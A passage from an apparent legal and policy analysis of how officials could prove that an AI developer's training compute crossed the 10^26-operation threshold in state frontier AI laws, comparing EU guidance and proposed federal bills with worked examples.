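C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they were used, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the average fraction of that peak the chips achieved.

Suppose a developer trained a model on 35,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The annex uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second for this chip. At full speed, the cluster would have performed:

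35,000 × 7,776,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 2.69 × 10^26 operations

Chips never run at full speed throughout training. They wait for data and for one another, and they stop when equipment fails. The result therefore depends on utilisation:

| Utilisation | Operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 40% | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 37.2% | 1.00 × 10^26 | Borderline |
| 35% | 9.4 × 10^25 | No |
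| 30% | 8.1 × 10^25 | No |

The state could prove the number of chips and the dates to the hour from invoices, and still lose because it can't show whether utilisation was 40% or 35%. If it used 50%, the figure the Commission assumes for two models in the annex, the developer would say that an assumption about those models proves nothing about its own run, which took hundreds or thousands of times more compute.

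The word "utilisation" is also ambiguous. Chip-monitoring software commonly reports the share of time in which a chip was doing any work. A chip can show 95% by that measure while achieving only 35% of its peak speed. An expert who confused the two would put the total at 2.6 × 10^26 operations and would be open to challenge on cross-examination.

When the number of chips changes during a run, the annex's method is to apply the formula to each period and add the results. If the developer in the example used 20,000 chips for the first 30 days and 35,000 for the other 60, the total at 40% utilisation is 9.2 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. An attorney general who had only the final month's invoice and assumed 35,000 chips throughout would wrongly conclude that the model was covered.

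#### From the architecture

The architecture-based approach ignores the chips. It multiplies the number of passes the model made through its training data by the number of operations in each pass. For large dense language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the annex gives an approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

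Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 31 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.1 × 10^13) = 9.3 × 10^25 operations. A token counts each time the model processes it. In one of the annex's examples, the model went through 61 billion distinct tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens.

This method avoids the problem of utilisation, but the formula overstates compute for many modern models if the state uses the total parameter count. These mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 250 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6 × 10^26 operations with the total parameter count, but 4.5 × 10^25 with the active parameters, which is less than half the threshold. The state therefore needs to know how many parameters the model uses for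 each token as well as how many it has.

The two methods are most useful together. If the hardware estimate for the first example ranges from 9.4 × 10^25 to 1.08 × 10^26 and the architecture gives 9.3 × 10^25, the lower figure is probably right for that training run, and the state needs to find other operations that count toward the threshold.

#### The 30% tolerance

The annex lets EU providers estimate compute by any method if, in their best judgement, the overall error is within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission allows this partly because companies may have to estimate before training is complete. Providers still have to document their assumptions and uncertainties.

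The state laws have no such margin. A developer that reports 9.4 × 10^25 to the Commission has given an acceptable estimate even if the true figure is 1.2 × 10^26, but that true figure makes its model a frontier model in California. A reported 1.1 × 10^26 is also consistent with a true total of 7.7 × 10^25, so the attorney general can't treat an EU estimate as proof of the exact count.

If the state's expert also claims accuracy only within 30%, the estimate must exceed about 1.43 × 10^26 for the whole range to be above the threshold. Under the preponderance standard, an estimate of 1.15 × 10^26 could suffice if the true figure is as likely to be higher as lower and the developer offers no better evidence. Still, an attorney general would sensibly prefer to bring cases where the estimate exceeds 1.43 × 10^26.

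### Which operations count in a close case

Even if both sides agree on what the chips did, they can disagree about which operations the law includes.

#### Number precision

Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, which are stored in fewer bits. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed above. If the developer in the example trained entirely in 8-bit precision and achieved 35% of that higher peak, its total would be 1.9 × 10^26 operations, not 9.4 × 10^25.

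If the developer argues that an 8-bit operation does less work and should count as half, the state should win. The state definitions refer to "integer or floating-point operations" without weighting them by precision, and the Commission also counts all operations equally in its annex. The state's expert also has to choose the right peak speed. Nvidia's published figures for the H100 include one that assumes the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. That figure is twice the speed in the annex, so using it would double the estimate.

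#### Repeated calculations

To save memory during training, engineers often discard some intermediate results and calculate them again later. Under the annex, an EU provider can leave this recomputation out of its compute count. The state laws don't mention it, but a literal reading of "operations" used to train the model would include it.

If a developer recalculated all the intermediate results, each parameter would need about eight operations per token instead of six. A hardware estimate of 1.08 × 10^26 operations would then include only 8.1 × 10^25 that count under the EU method. The developer would urge the court to adopt the Commission's approach, and the state would reply that legislators could have written an exception if they had wanted one.

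#### Reinforcement learning

All three state definitions count the compute a developer later uses for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and further training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. If the original training run used 9.4 × 10^25 operations, reinforcement learning could bring the total above the threshold.

Suppose the developer used 10,000 chips for 30 days at 30% utilisation. That adds 7.7 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26. But perhaps 80% of those operations generated the model's attempts and only 20% adjusted its parameters. If only the adjustments count, the total is 9.6 × 10^25 and the law doesn't cover the model.

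The states' text supports the higher figure because it includes "computing for" reinforcement learning without separating its stages. The annex also gives that figure some support, since the Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data for training, including data the developer discards. The developer's best support in the annex is a narrower exclusion for auxiliary models, such as a separate model that scores the attempts. The state would therefore need records that divide the reinforcement learning compute into generation, scoring and parameter updates.

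### Tests for expert evidence

Neither side can prove a compute total without an engineer to explain it, and the judge can exclude the engineer's testimony if the method or reasoning behind it is too weak.

The main California authority on expert evidence is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small dental-implant company claimed huge lost profits because its expert assumed that it would have become one of the industry's leaders. The state's Supreme Court held that judges must exclude expert opinion that is speculative, or that rests on reasons the underlying material doesn't support. An engineer who assumes 40% utilisation because "that is typical" would be vulnerable to the same objection, unlike one who takes the figure from the developer's records or from tests of the same software on the same chips. California separately requires new scientific techniques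 to be generally accepted among scientists.

Courts in New York and Illinois also ask whether a new scientific method is generally accepted in its field, a test from the 1923 federal appeals court decision *Frye v. United States*. A developer would struggle to exclude either method under this test, because multiplying chips by time and speed is hardly new and the annex cites published research for the 6 × P × D formula. Challenging the inputs would be more likely to succeed.

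In *Parker v. Mobil Oil* (2006), New York's highest court held that experts don't always have to quantify a person's exposure to a toxic substance precisely. But it rejected expert testimony that described a petrol station worker's exposure to benzene, which he blamed for his leukaemia, only in general terms such as "frequent". Similarly, an engineer testifying for the state could give a range for a training run's total compute if a recognised method supports it, but testimony that the run was "enormous" would fail.

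### Evidence and its weaknesses

Each kind of record answers only part of the question:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs and configuration files | Chips, dates, tokens processed, precision and parameters | The developer controls them, and one log may cover several projects |
| Cloud invoices | Chip-hours and dates (75.6 million chip-hours in the 90-day example) | They show neither utilisation nor which model the customer trained |
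| Chip purchases | The most computing a company could have done | It may have used the chips to serve customers, or rented them out |
| Electricity records | When a cluster ran and roughly how hard | They don't identify the model |
| System cards and transparency reports | Release dates, and sometimes an acknowledgement that the law applies | The state laws don't require a compute figure |
| Statements to investors | Budgets, plans and claims about scale | Companies exaggerate, and often give only comparisons |

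Training logs are the best evidence because they can supply nearly every input to both formulas. The attorney general could check whether the developer's logs are complete by demanding invoices from the cloud company, which has less reason than the developer to resist and can't easily change its billing records to suit a customer.

Electricity records give a rougher check. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 35,000 chips would use about 106 million kilowatt-hours in the 90-day example. If the true draw was 1.6 kilowatts, the same electricity use would mean only about 30,600 chips, and the total at 40% utilisation would fall from 1.08 × 10^26 to 9.4 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold. Power data can reveal a hidden cluster but can't show whether a developer narrowly crossed the threshold.

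The state can use a developer's statements to investors against it. If the developer told investors that its new model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train but tells the court that it took 9 × 10^25, it has to explain why it gave one of them a false figure. A claim such as "five times the compute of our last model" proves little unless the state also knows how much compute the last model took.

#### Whistleblowers

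An employee may be the only person who knows the total training compute and is willing to report it. An employee who doesn't have the figures can still tell the attorney general what the training run was called, which cluster it used and where the company keeps its logs. The state can then write a subpoena specific enough to pass the *Brovelli* test.

The special whistleblower protections in California and Illinois are for employees who manage safety risks, so they may not cover an infrastructure engineer who monitors the chips. However, SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower protections and expressly refers to other employees' right to report violations of the Act. The general law protects an employee who reasonably believed there was a violation, even if the company turns out to be below the threshold.

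SB 53 gives covered employees an unusually strong case if their company retaliates against them for making a report. The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the report contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees.

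Employees may also worry about taking confidential documents. Federal law protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a state official solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't excuse illegal ways of obtaining the document, such as breaking into a system, so a careful employee would describe the records to the attorney general, who could then subpoena them.

An employee's recollection of a colleague mentioning "about 10^26" can justify an investigation, but it is limited as proof because the figure may have described a plan or several models together, or the company may have corrected it later.

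#### EU notifications

A developer that also sells its model in Europe should already have sent the Commission a compute estimate, because any model above the state threshold is also far above the EU's.

The attorney general probably can't get the developer's EU filing from the Commission. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect confidential information and lets it share that information with regulators outside the EU only under confidentiality arrangements. No such arrangement with an American state appears to be public. But Article 78 binds only the authorities, so the attorney general can ask the developer for its own copy and the working papers behind it, subject to the usual protection for trade secrets.

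An EU figure of 2.4 × 10^26 would be strong evidence that the developer crossed the state threshold. A figure of 1.1 × 10^26 would be much weaker, because of the 30% tolerance and because the EU total includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, which a state court might leave out. The state total could be higher than the EU figure if the notice omits recomputation. The working papers are more useful than the reported total, because an expert can use them to recalculate compute under the state's definition.

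#### Outside estimates

Researchers can estimate a model's compute from public information, but their estimates are much more useful for choosing whom to investigate than for proving a close case. Suppose press reports and satellite images suggest that a company used 25,000 to 50,000 H100 chips for 60 to 100 days, and an expert thinks 30% to 45% utilisation is plausible. The low figures give a total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations and the high ones give 1.9 × 10^26, a fivefold range that includes the threshold.

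Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used in AI, has published estimates for several leading models, including about 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4. That is five times the state threshold of 10^26, so the model would still be covered if the estimate were four times too high. An estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 with the same error would not prove that a model crossed the threshold, because the true figure could be below 4 × 10^25.

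An attorney general can't infer compute from quality, because a company's newer and better model may have taken less computing to train than an earlier one. Epoch also concluded that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had shifted its effort towards improving a model after its original training run.

No comparable estimates appear to be public for the leading closed models of 2026. Companies have little reason to disclose chip counts and training times, and the compute used for reinforcement learning is particularly hard to estimate from outside. An attorney general would have to start with a model's performance and the company's known computing capacity, and then obtain the records.

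### Proving what a developer intended

In California and New York, a developer can be covered before it reaches 10^26 operations if it has begun training and intends to go that far. Courts routinely infer intention from documents and conduct. The most useful documents would be:

- the configuration file for the run, which may set the number of parameters and the target number of tokens;
- reservations for chips and electricity, with their end dates;
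- budgets and presentations to the board;
- forecasts of how the model would perform at its final size;
- a notice to the European Commission at the planning stage.

Suppose the configuration file specifies 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens. The architecture formula gives 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If the company stops after 18 trillion tokens because the results are disappointing, it has used only 5.4 × 10^25. The file is good evidence that, when it started training, the company intended to cross the threshold.

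The developer could reply that a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a run that fell short didn't produce one, and the developer never initiated the training of one. The state could answer that this reading would leave the words "intends to use" in the definition of a frontier developer with almost no effect. A court will probably prefer the state's reading, at least for the period before the company abandoned its plan. Duties that depend on releasing a frontier model may still not apply, because the smaller model that the company eventually sells may not be one.

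Intent to cross the threshold is harder to prove when a developer's plans were conditional. The developer may have reserved extra chips in case equipment failed. An internal message that makes continuing depend on good test results supports the developer, unless other messages show that everyone expected the tests to succeed. Illinois's definition omits intention, so there the same documents would serve only to show what kind of training the company had initiated.

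### Lost records and records that nobody kept

None of the three laws requires a developer to keep its training logs. SB 53 and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* require developers to keep for five years the information they redact from published documents. The Illinois General Assembly also requires developers to keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. A company that has published nothing because it thinks it is exempt has no redactions or audit report to keep.

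A company is in a worse position if it destroys evidence after it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, which is at the latest when it receives a subpoena. California courts can punish the destruction, and the state's Evidence Code lets a jury consider a party's wilful suppression of evidence. New York courts can tell a jury that it may assume the lost records would have hurt the company, and for some purposes negligence is enough.

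A company that never recorded utilisation has not destroyed evidence, and the state still bears the burden of proof. Under California's Evidence Code, however, juries should distrust weak evidence from a party that could have produced stronger evidence. If a developer offers a rough calculation of 9.6 × 10^25 operations when its cloud account could show the exact hours, a jury may discount the calculation. The EU court was stricter with Zalando, allowing the Commission to count all of its users because the company could not separate them.

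If the logs are missing, an expert may still be able to reconstruct the total. The expert can count the parameters in the finished model exactly, and the company may have kept the training data. If the records show 600 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.08 × 10^26 without any information about the chips. The remaining uncertainty is how many times the model processed the data, and the attorney general can ask engineers about that under oath.

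Lawyers advise developers to write a coverage memorandum, which could become important evidence. A memorandum written before training shows what the company counted and why, and can support its claim of good faith. The company may claim that the memorandum is privileged, but privilege covers communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts, so the state could still obtain the number of chips and tokens.

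### Size thresholds under other laws

There appears to be no reported decision in which a state had to prove a disputed size threshold like this one under a privacy law. The closest parallel is California's Consumer Privacy Act, which applies only to businesses above certain levels of revenue or personal data. The attorney general's first public enforcement action under the Act ended in a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora in 2022, so no court had to decide whether Sephora met the size test. A retailer of its size also had little reason to dispute it.

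Employment law offers a clearer ruling, although a private employee brought the case. The federal ban on workplace discrimination applies only to employers with at least 15 employees. In *Arbaugh v. Y & H Corporation* (2006), a restaurant argued that it had too few employees only after losing a harassment trial. The US Supreme Court held that the 15-employee minimum was part of what the employee had to prove, not a limit on the court's power to hear the case, so the restaurant had raised the point too late.

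State courts don't have to read their frontier AI laws the same way, but the reasoning applies to those laws too. The attorney general would have to allege and prove the compute total, and the developer would have to dispute it in time. A developer that argued only that its safety framework was adequate could lose the chance to argue that the law didn't require one.

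## Federal designs: the 2023 reporting order and the 2026 draft bill

No state law requires a company to confirm that it is below the threshold, so a state attorney general who suspects that a silent developer is above it has almost no information to start with. The federal government came close to requiring such statements in 2024. That proposal, a California bill from the same year and two congressional texts from 2026 fall between the EU's method and the states', and none is in force.

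| Text | Main test | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Dead; President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule (September 2024) | A training run above 10^26 operations, or a very large computing cluster | Dead; no final rule appears to have followed |
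| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs | Dead; Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Revenue above $500 million for large developers | Discussion draft; its frontier rules continue in the bill below |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | 10^26 operations, plus revenue and AI spending for larger developers | Pending; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it |

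### The 2023 order and the 2024 reporting rule

President Biden based Executive Order 14110 on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, even with safeguards. The compute figures in the table applied until the department set its own technical conditions. It could change those conditions without new legislation, much as the European Commission can amend the EU threshold.

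Companies had to report their training plans, their security measures, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and the results of tests for dangerous behaviour. The order required these reports "on an ongoing basis" but set no dates. Companies below the threshold did not have to confirm that they had nothing to report.

A rule that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in September 2024 would have required a US company to notify the bureau every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. The same duty would have applied to anyone acquiring a computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second and very fast internal connections. After each notice, the bureau would have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days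 to answer any follow-up. The bureau expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

For seven quarters after reporting an activity, a company had to report any new activities or affirm that it had none. If it filed its only report on 15 April 2027, for example, the affirmations would run until 15 January 2029. A company that had never reported anything did not have to affirm anything, so a developer that estimated every training run at 9.8 × 10^25 operations would not have had to file anything unless it owned a very large cluster.

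The cluster test would have covered some of those developers. Its threshold, a peak of 10^20 operations a second, takes about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 16-bit precision. A company with that many chips would have had to notify the bureau even if it claimed to have trained no large model, and the bureau could then have asked how it was using them. But the 35,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could pass 10^26 operations in 90 days with about a third of that peak speed. If a developer rented its chips, the cloud company would probably have made the report.

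### What a negative answer adds to a coverage dispute

Requiring companies to say so when they have nothing to report helps an authority choose whom to investigate. Suppose 40 companies must answer, and 6 report a covered model, 33 deny having one and 1 doesn't reply. The authority can start with the company that didn't reply and check the 33 denials against chip purchases, electricity use and tips from employees.

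Requiring developers to affirm that they had no covered training run also changes what they can say later. A developer that has kept silent can claim that it never considered the law or that it read an unclear definition differently. A developer that has affirmed four times that it had no covered run must have considered the question, and a knowingly false statement to a federal agency is a crime. The authority still has to prove the compute total to show that the affirmation was false, but it can ask how the company reached its answer while the logs still exist and the engineers still work there.

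Honest companies also benefit, because regular answers based on a documented method are good evidence that a company near the threshold took care. That evidence would matter for an EU fine or the size of a state penalty. A company that tracks its compute can answer in a few minutes.

The 2024 proposal would have produced weaker evidence than this, because the affirmation contained no number. A company at 9.9 × 10^25 operations would have sent the same statement as a company at 10^22. If the bureau had asked each company for its largest total to the nearest power of ten, it would have known which denials to check, and companies would have revealed less about their methods than they do in most product announcements.

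### California's vetoed SB 1047

SB 1047, the 2024 predecessor of California's current Act, added a cost test to the compute threshold. A covered model had to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that computing had to have cost more than $100 million at the average cloud price when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Because the definition relied on the developer's assessment, a state that disagreed would have had to show that the assessment was unreasonable.

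Whether SB 1047 covered a model could depend on the price of computing. The 90-day run on 35,000 chips used 75.6 million chip-hours and, at 40% utilisation, about 1.08 × 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $151 million and SB 1047 would have covered the model, but at $1.30 it cost $98 million and the model would have been exempt. A company could also have argued about which cloud prices belonged in the average.

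The bill was clearer than current California law about fine-tuning another developer's model. A modified version of a covered model became a separate covered model if the company modifying it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. A company that added 10^23 operations would have known it was outside the rule, whereas under SB 53 it has to guess whether the original training counts.

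From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figures by regulation, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The $100 million test would have stayed in the statute, so the agency could have lowered the compute threshold to cover more efficient models, but not models that cost less than $100 million to train.

As introduced in February 2024, the bill was closer to the EU's law. It also covered models that could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. A developer could escape the main duties by determining that its model had no hazardous capabilities, but it had to certify this to a new state division under penalty of perjury. This resembled the EU's rebuttal process, except that the certification took effect without official approval. Legislators later removed these provisions. Newsom vetoed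 the final bill partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could miss dangerous smaller ones.

### The 2026 bills: who would be covered

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the 269-page text defines large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same figure as in the state laws. On 23 July the two introduced a narrower bill developed from the draft, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

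The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces their revenue test. A large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates. A very large one must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The two tests can sort the same companies differently:

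| Company | State laws | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a model of 2 × 10^26 operations, $90 million in revenue last year and $1.2 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| Software group with a model of 1.5 × 10^26, $40 billion in revenue last year and $600 million in AI spending over 36 months | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer |
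| AI company with a model of 4 × 10^26, $6 billion in revenue last year and $15 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |

Like New York's original cost test, the federal test catches well-funded start-ups with little revenue. The bill applies the test on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company can change category mid-year. A newly large developer then has 90 days to comply. But as with New York's cost test, outsiders would struggle to check which costs are "attributable" to AI development.

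The definition of an affiliate mentions control "through an intermediary" but omits direct control, a flaw that a company could exploit. Under a literal reading, a parent company that directly owns an AI developer is not its affiliate, so the parent's revenue and spending wouldn't count. A court might correct the mistake, but Congress could do so more reliably with a one-word change.

### Who would decide coverage under the FRONTIER Act

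Under the 2026 draft bill, developers would classify themselves, as they do under the state laws. Large frontier developers would have to file a disclosure statement with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would publish a list of those that had filed. The statement would closely match the one New York requires and wouldn't include a compute figure. The bill doesn't provide for designation or require a company to state that it isn't covered. It also gives the Under Secretary no general power to demand records from a company that hasn't filed, so it would do less than the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to identify a covered developer that doesn't file.

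The penalties are much higher. A company that doesn't register would owe $10,000 a day, ten times the New York fine, so a 425-day delay would cost it $4.25 million. Other breaches of the transparency rules, such as a missing framework, would carry a maximum penalty of $1 million a day, while in California the penalty for a missing framework might be $1 million in total. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in, would have to sue for the money, so a judge would make the first official decision on whether the company is covered.

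The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development or use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power is the closest the bill comes to designation, because the order must name the developer and the model, and the Secretary can issue it on their own initiative. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence, presumably including evidence that the model crossed 10^26 operations. An order would also cover later models that its recipients train largely on the named model's outputs, even if those models fall below the threshold. No state law covers distilled models in this way.

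The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though the bill would require this official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold.

#### What a licensed verifier could find

Both texts rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by the federal government to assess how well developers control catastrophic risk. The June draft required every large frontier developer to hire one, according to a question-and-answer document from Lori Trahan's office (2026). The July bill requires this only of very large developers. Other large developers must instead have an annual audit by a third party that needs no licence.

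As with an Illinois auditor, a company would hire a verifier only after accepting that it is covered, but the verifier might find that the company had wrongly treated another of its models as exempt. The verifier would be better placed than an Illinois auditor to expose the mistake, because it can demand unredacted records, must report at least every six months and must disclose any material limit on its access. Its report also goes to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, whereas the Illinois agency gets only a redacted copy from the company. A verifier has less reason than an ordinary auditor to please its client, because the government can revoke its licence, but the developer still chooses the verifier and presumably pays it.

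### What preemption would do to state coverage decisions

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would preempt, or displace, some state AI laws. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

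The word "new" would cause the first dispute. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 aren't new. A developer could answer that a ban on enforcing laws must cover existing laws, and could cite the sponsors' summary. The developer's reading seems stronger, but a court could decide otherwise.

If the developer is right, most state coverage disputes would end unresolved. An attorney general who had spent a year obtaining training logs could lose the case before proving the count, because the bill has no exception for violations that happened before it passed. Laws that apply to everyone would survive, so California could probably continue its unfair competition and public nuisance suit against OpenAI. An unfair competition claim based only on a breach of SB 53 would be much weaker.

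The ban would apply to anyone who builds an AI model, whatever its size, so it would protect companies that the federal requirements don't cover. The software group in the table above would no longer have to publish a framework under California law, and the federal bill wouldn't require one. States also couldn't impose new catastrophic-risk reporting on the developer of a distilled model of 5 × 10^24 operations. The ban would also start before the federal framework requirement, because the bill sets no later start date for the ban but gives large developers a year after enactment to publish a framework.

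Trahan has since proposed a floor that would let more protective state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is more protective. This is difficult because, as the table shows, the states' test is stricter for the software group and the federal test is stricter for the start-up, so neither law is more protective for every company. Courts could compare the laws as a whole or duty by duty. If they went duty by duty, they might have to decide whether each law covered a company before deciding which one applied. Trahan's office released a summary of the change on 19 November but not the full text.

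#### The position in early December 2026

The two sponsors now appear to want different bills. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported on 24 November that Obernolte hopes the House will pass the summer version before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him, and that her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so she has little reason to hurry. The summer version has a poor chance of passing in the remaining weeks, especially since the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from another bill.

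The length of any ban on state laws is also unsettled. The June draft would have blocked them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), while the July bill sets no end date. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, attacked the three-year version at a debate on 1 December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Fiefia's own bill, which failed this year after the White House opposed it, used the states' thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million.

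The Justice Department could also challenge a state law in court, and a December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to do so. Such a case would challenge the whole statute, so the compute used for a particular model would hardly matter. A developer sued in New York could raise the same objections in its defence and ask the judge to rule on them before looking at any training logs. Until a court or Congress accepts these objections, developers still have to classify themselves under the state laws.

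## The same five disputes under each law

To show how the four laws differ, this section applies each of them to the same five invented developers, all of which have trained a general-purpose model. The examples are set in the spring of 2028, when every duty in the Illinois Act will apply, and assume that none of the laws has changed since December 2026.

- **Alder** trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and had $300 million in revenue last year.
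- **Birch** distilled a model with 8 × 10^24 operations. It performs almost as well as the leading models and has 40,000 business customers in the EU.
- **Cedar** trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and had $450 million in revenue last year.
- **Dogwood** had $2 billion in revenue last year. It puts its model's compute at 9.5 × 10^25 operations, while outside researchers estimate 1.3 × 10^26.
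- **Elm** trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, uses it only inside the company, and had $1 billion in revenue last year.

Every developer except Elm sells access to its model in the EU and in all three states.

### Alder: over the EU threshold, far below the states'

In the EU, Alder makes the first decision when it plans the training run. It can see that the total will pass 10^25 operations, so it has two weeks to notify the Commission, whatever its revenue. It can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it has to prove this. If the leading models of 2028 took 6 × 10^26 operations, Alder's took a twentieth of that, which helps its case. A programming score close to theirs would weaken it. The systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission decides, and Alder can challenge a rejection in the General Court.

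Alder's size gives it little protection. In its guidelines, the European Commission promised particular consideration for companies that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025, but that promise applied to the period just after the duties began. The maximum fine for failing to notify is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alder that is €15 million, which is 5.5% of its turnover at $1.10 to the euro.

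In the three states, Alder compares its total with 10^26 and correctly concludes that it has no duties. It files nothing, and no official has to check. An attorney general who disagreed would have to prove that the run used more than three times as much compute as Alder counted. The threshold spares a small company unnecessary work if its model lags behind the leading ones. But if efficient training has made the model as capable as those, the states' frontier AI laws miss it and give officials no way to add it.

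### Birch: a small model with large abilities

Whether Birch must notify the Commission in the EU depends on which compute it counts. Suppose it ran another company's openly available model on its own chips to produce training examples, then trained its smaller model on them. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the original model but include the compute used to generate private examples. If Birch's 8 × 10^24 omits 2.5 × 10^24 operations of generation, the true total is 1.05 × 10^25, and Birch should have notified the Commission. But the guidelines also exclude compute used for publicly accessible synthetic data, so Birch could get back below the threshold by publishing the examples, though that would also help its competitors.

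If 8 × 10^24 is the correct total, then on the Commission's reading Birch has no duty to notify, and the Commission has to act first. It must show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Birch's 40,000 business customers help show impact, since the Act presumes a high impact on the market from 10,000. A customer that builds products on the model can also complain to the AI Office, but only about an infringement. If Birch has met its ordinary duties, the complaint would serve only as a tip. The extra duties begin when Birch receives the designation. Birch can then sue in the General Court or, after six months, ask the Commission to reassess.

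None of the three states' frontier AI laws covers Birch, because 8 × 10^24 is 8% of their threshold and no official can designate a model. The result could have been different if Birch had made the small model another way. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) counts the original training run together with later "material modifications" to an existing model, and the other two states use the same words. If Birch had trained a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations, deleted some of its parameters and retrained the rest, the original total would probably count toward the smaller version. For a new model trained on the large model's answers, the count starts from zero. Two models of the same size and ability could therefore have different legal status because their developers made them differently.

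### Cedar: a frontier model and revenue just under the limit

In the EU, Cedar must notify the Commission. Its training run uses twelve times the threshold of 10^25 operations, so Cedar has little chance of rebutting the presumption. It must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks from the moment the run crosses that threshold.

Under the state laws, Cedar is a frontier developer and applies the revenue test itself each January. By its own figures, it isn't a large frontier developer, so it must issue a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a framework or register. None of the three penalty clauses applies to it.

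An attorney general could dispute this by looking at Cedar's owners. Suppose the investor that controls Cedar also controls a chip rental company with $70 million in revenue. The two companies together earned $520 million, which would make Cedar large. But if Cedar paid $30 million of that $70 million, the group earned only $490 million from outsiders. The three laws add up the "annual gross revenues" of a developer and its affiliates without specifying whether to remove sales within the group. Accountants normally remove them when they combine a group's accounts, which favours Cedar, but the word "gross" gives the state an argument for counting them.

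The state has to prove the revenue, but audited accounts make this much easier than proving compute. If the state wins, Cedar has owed a framework and registration since 1 January 2028, and Illinois required it to hire an auditor by 31 March. While the dispute runs, Cedar will in practice meet only the lighter duties. In New York and Illinois, the agency that keeps the register could decide the question at a hearing on a daily fine, subject to review in court. California would have to sue. If Cedar is growing, both routes would soon become irrelevant, because 2028 revenue above $500 million would make it large from 1 January 2029 anyway.

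### Dogwood: two estimates on either side of 10^26

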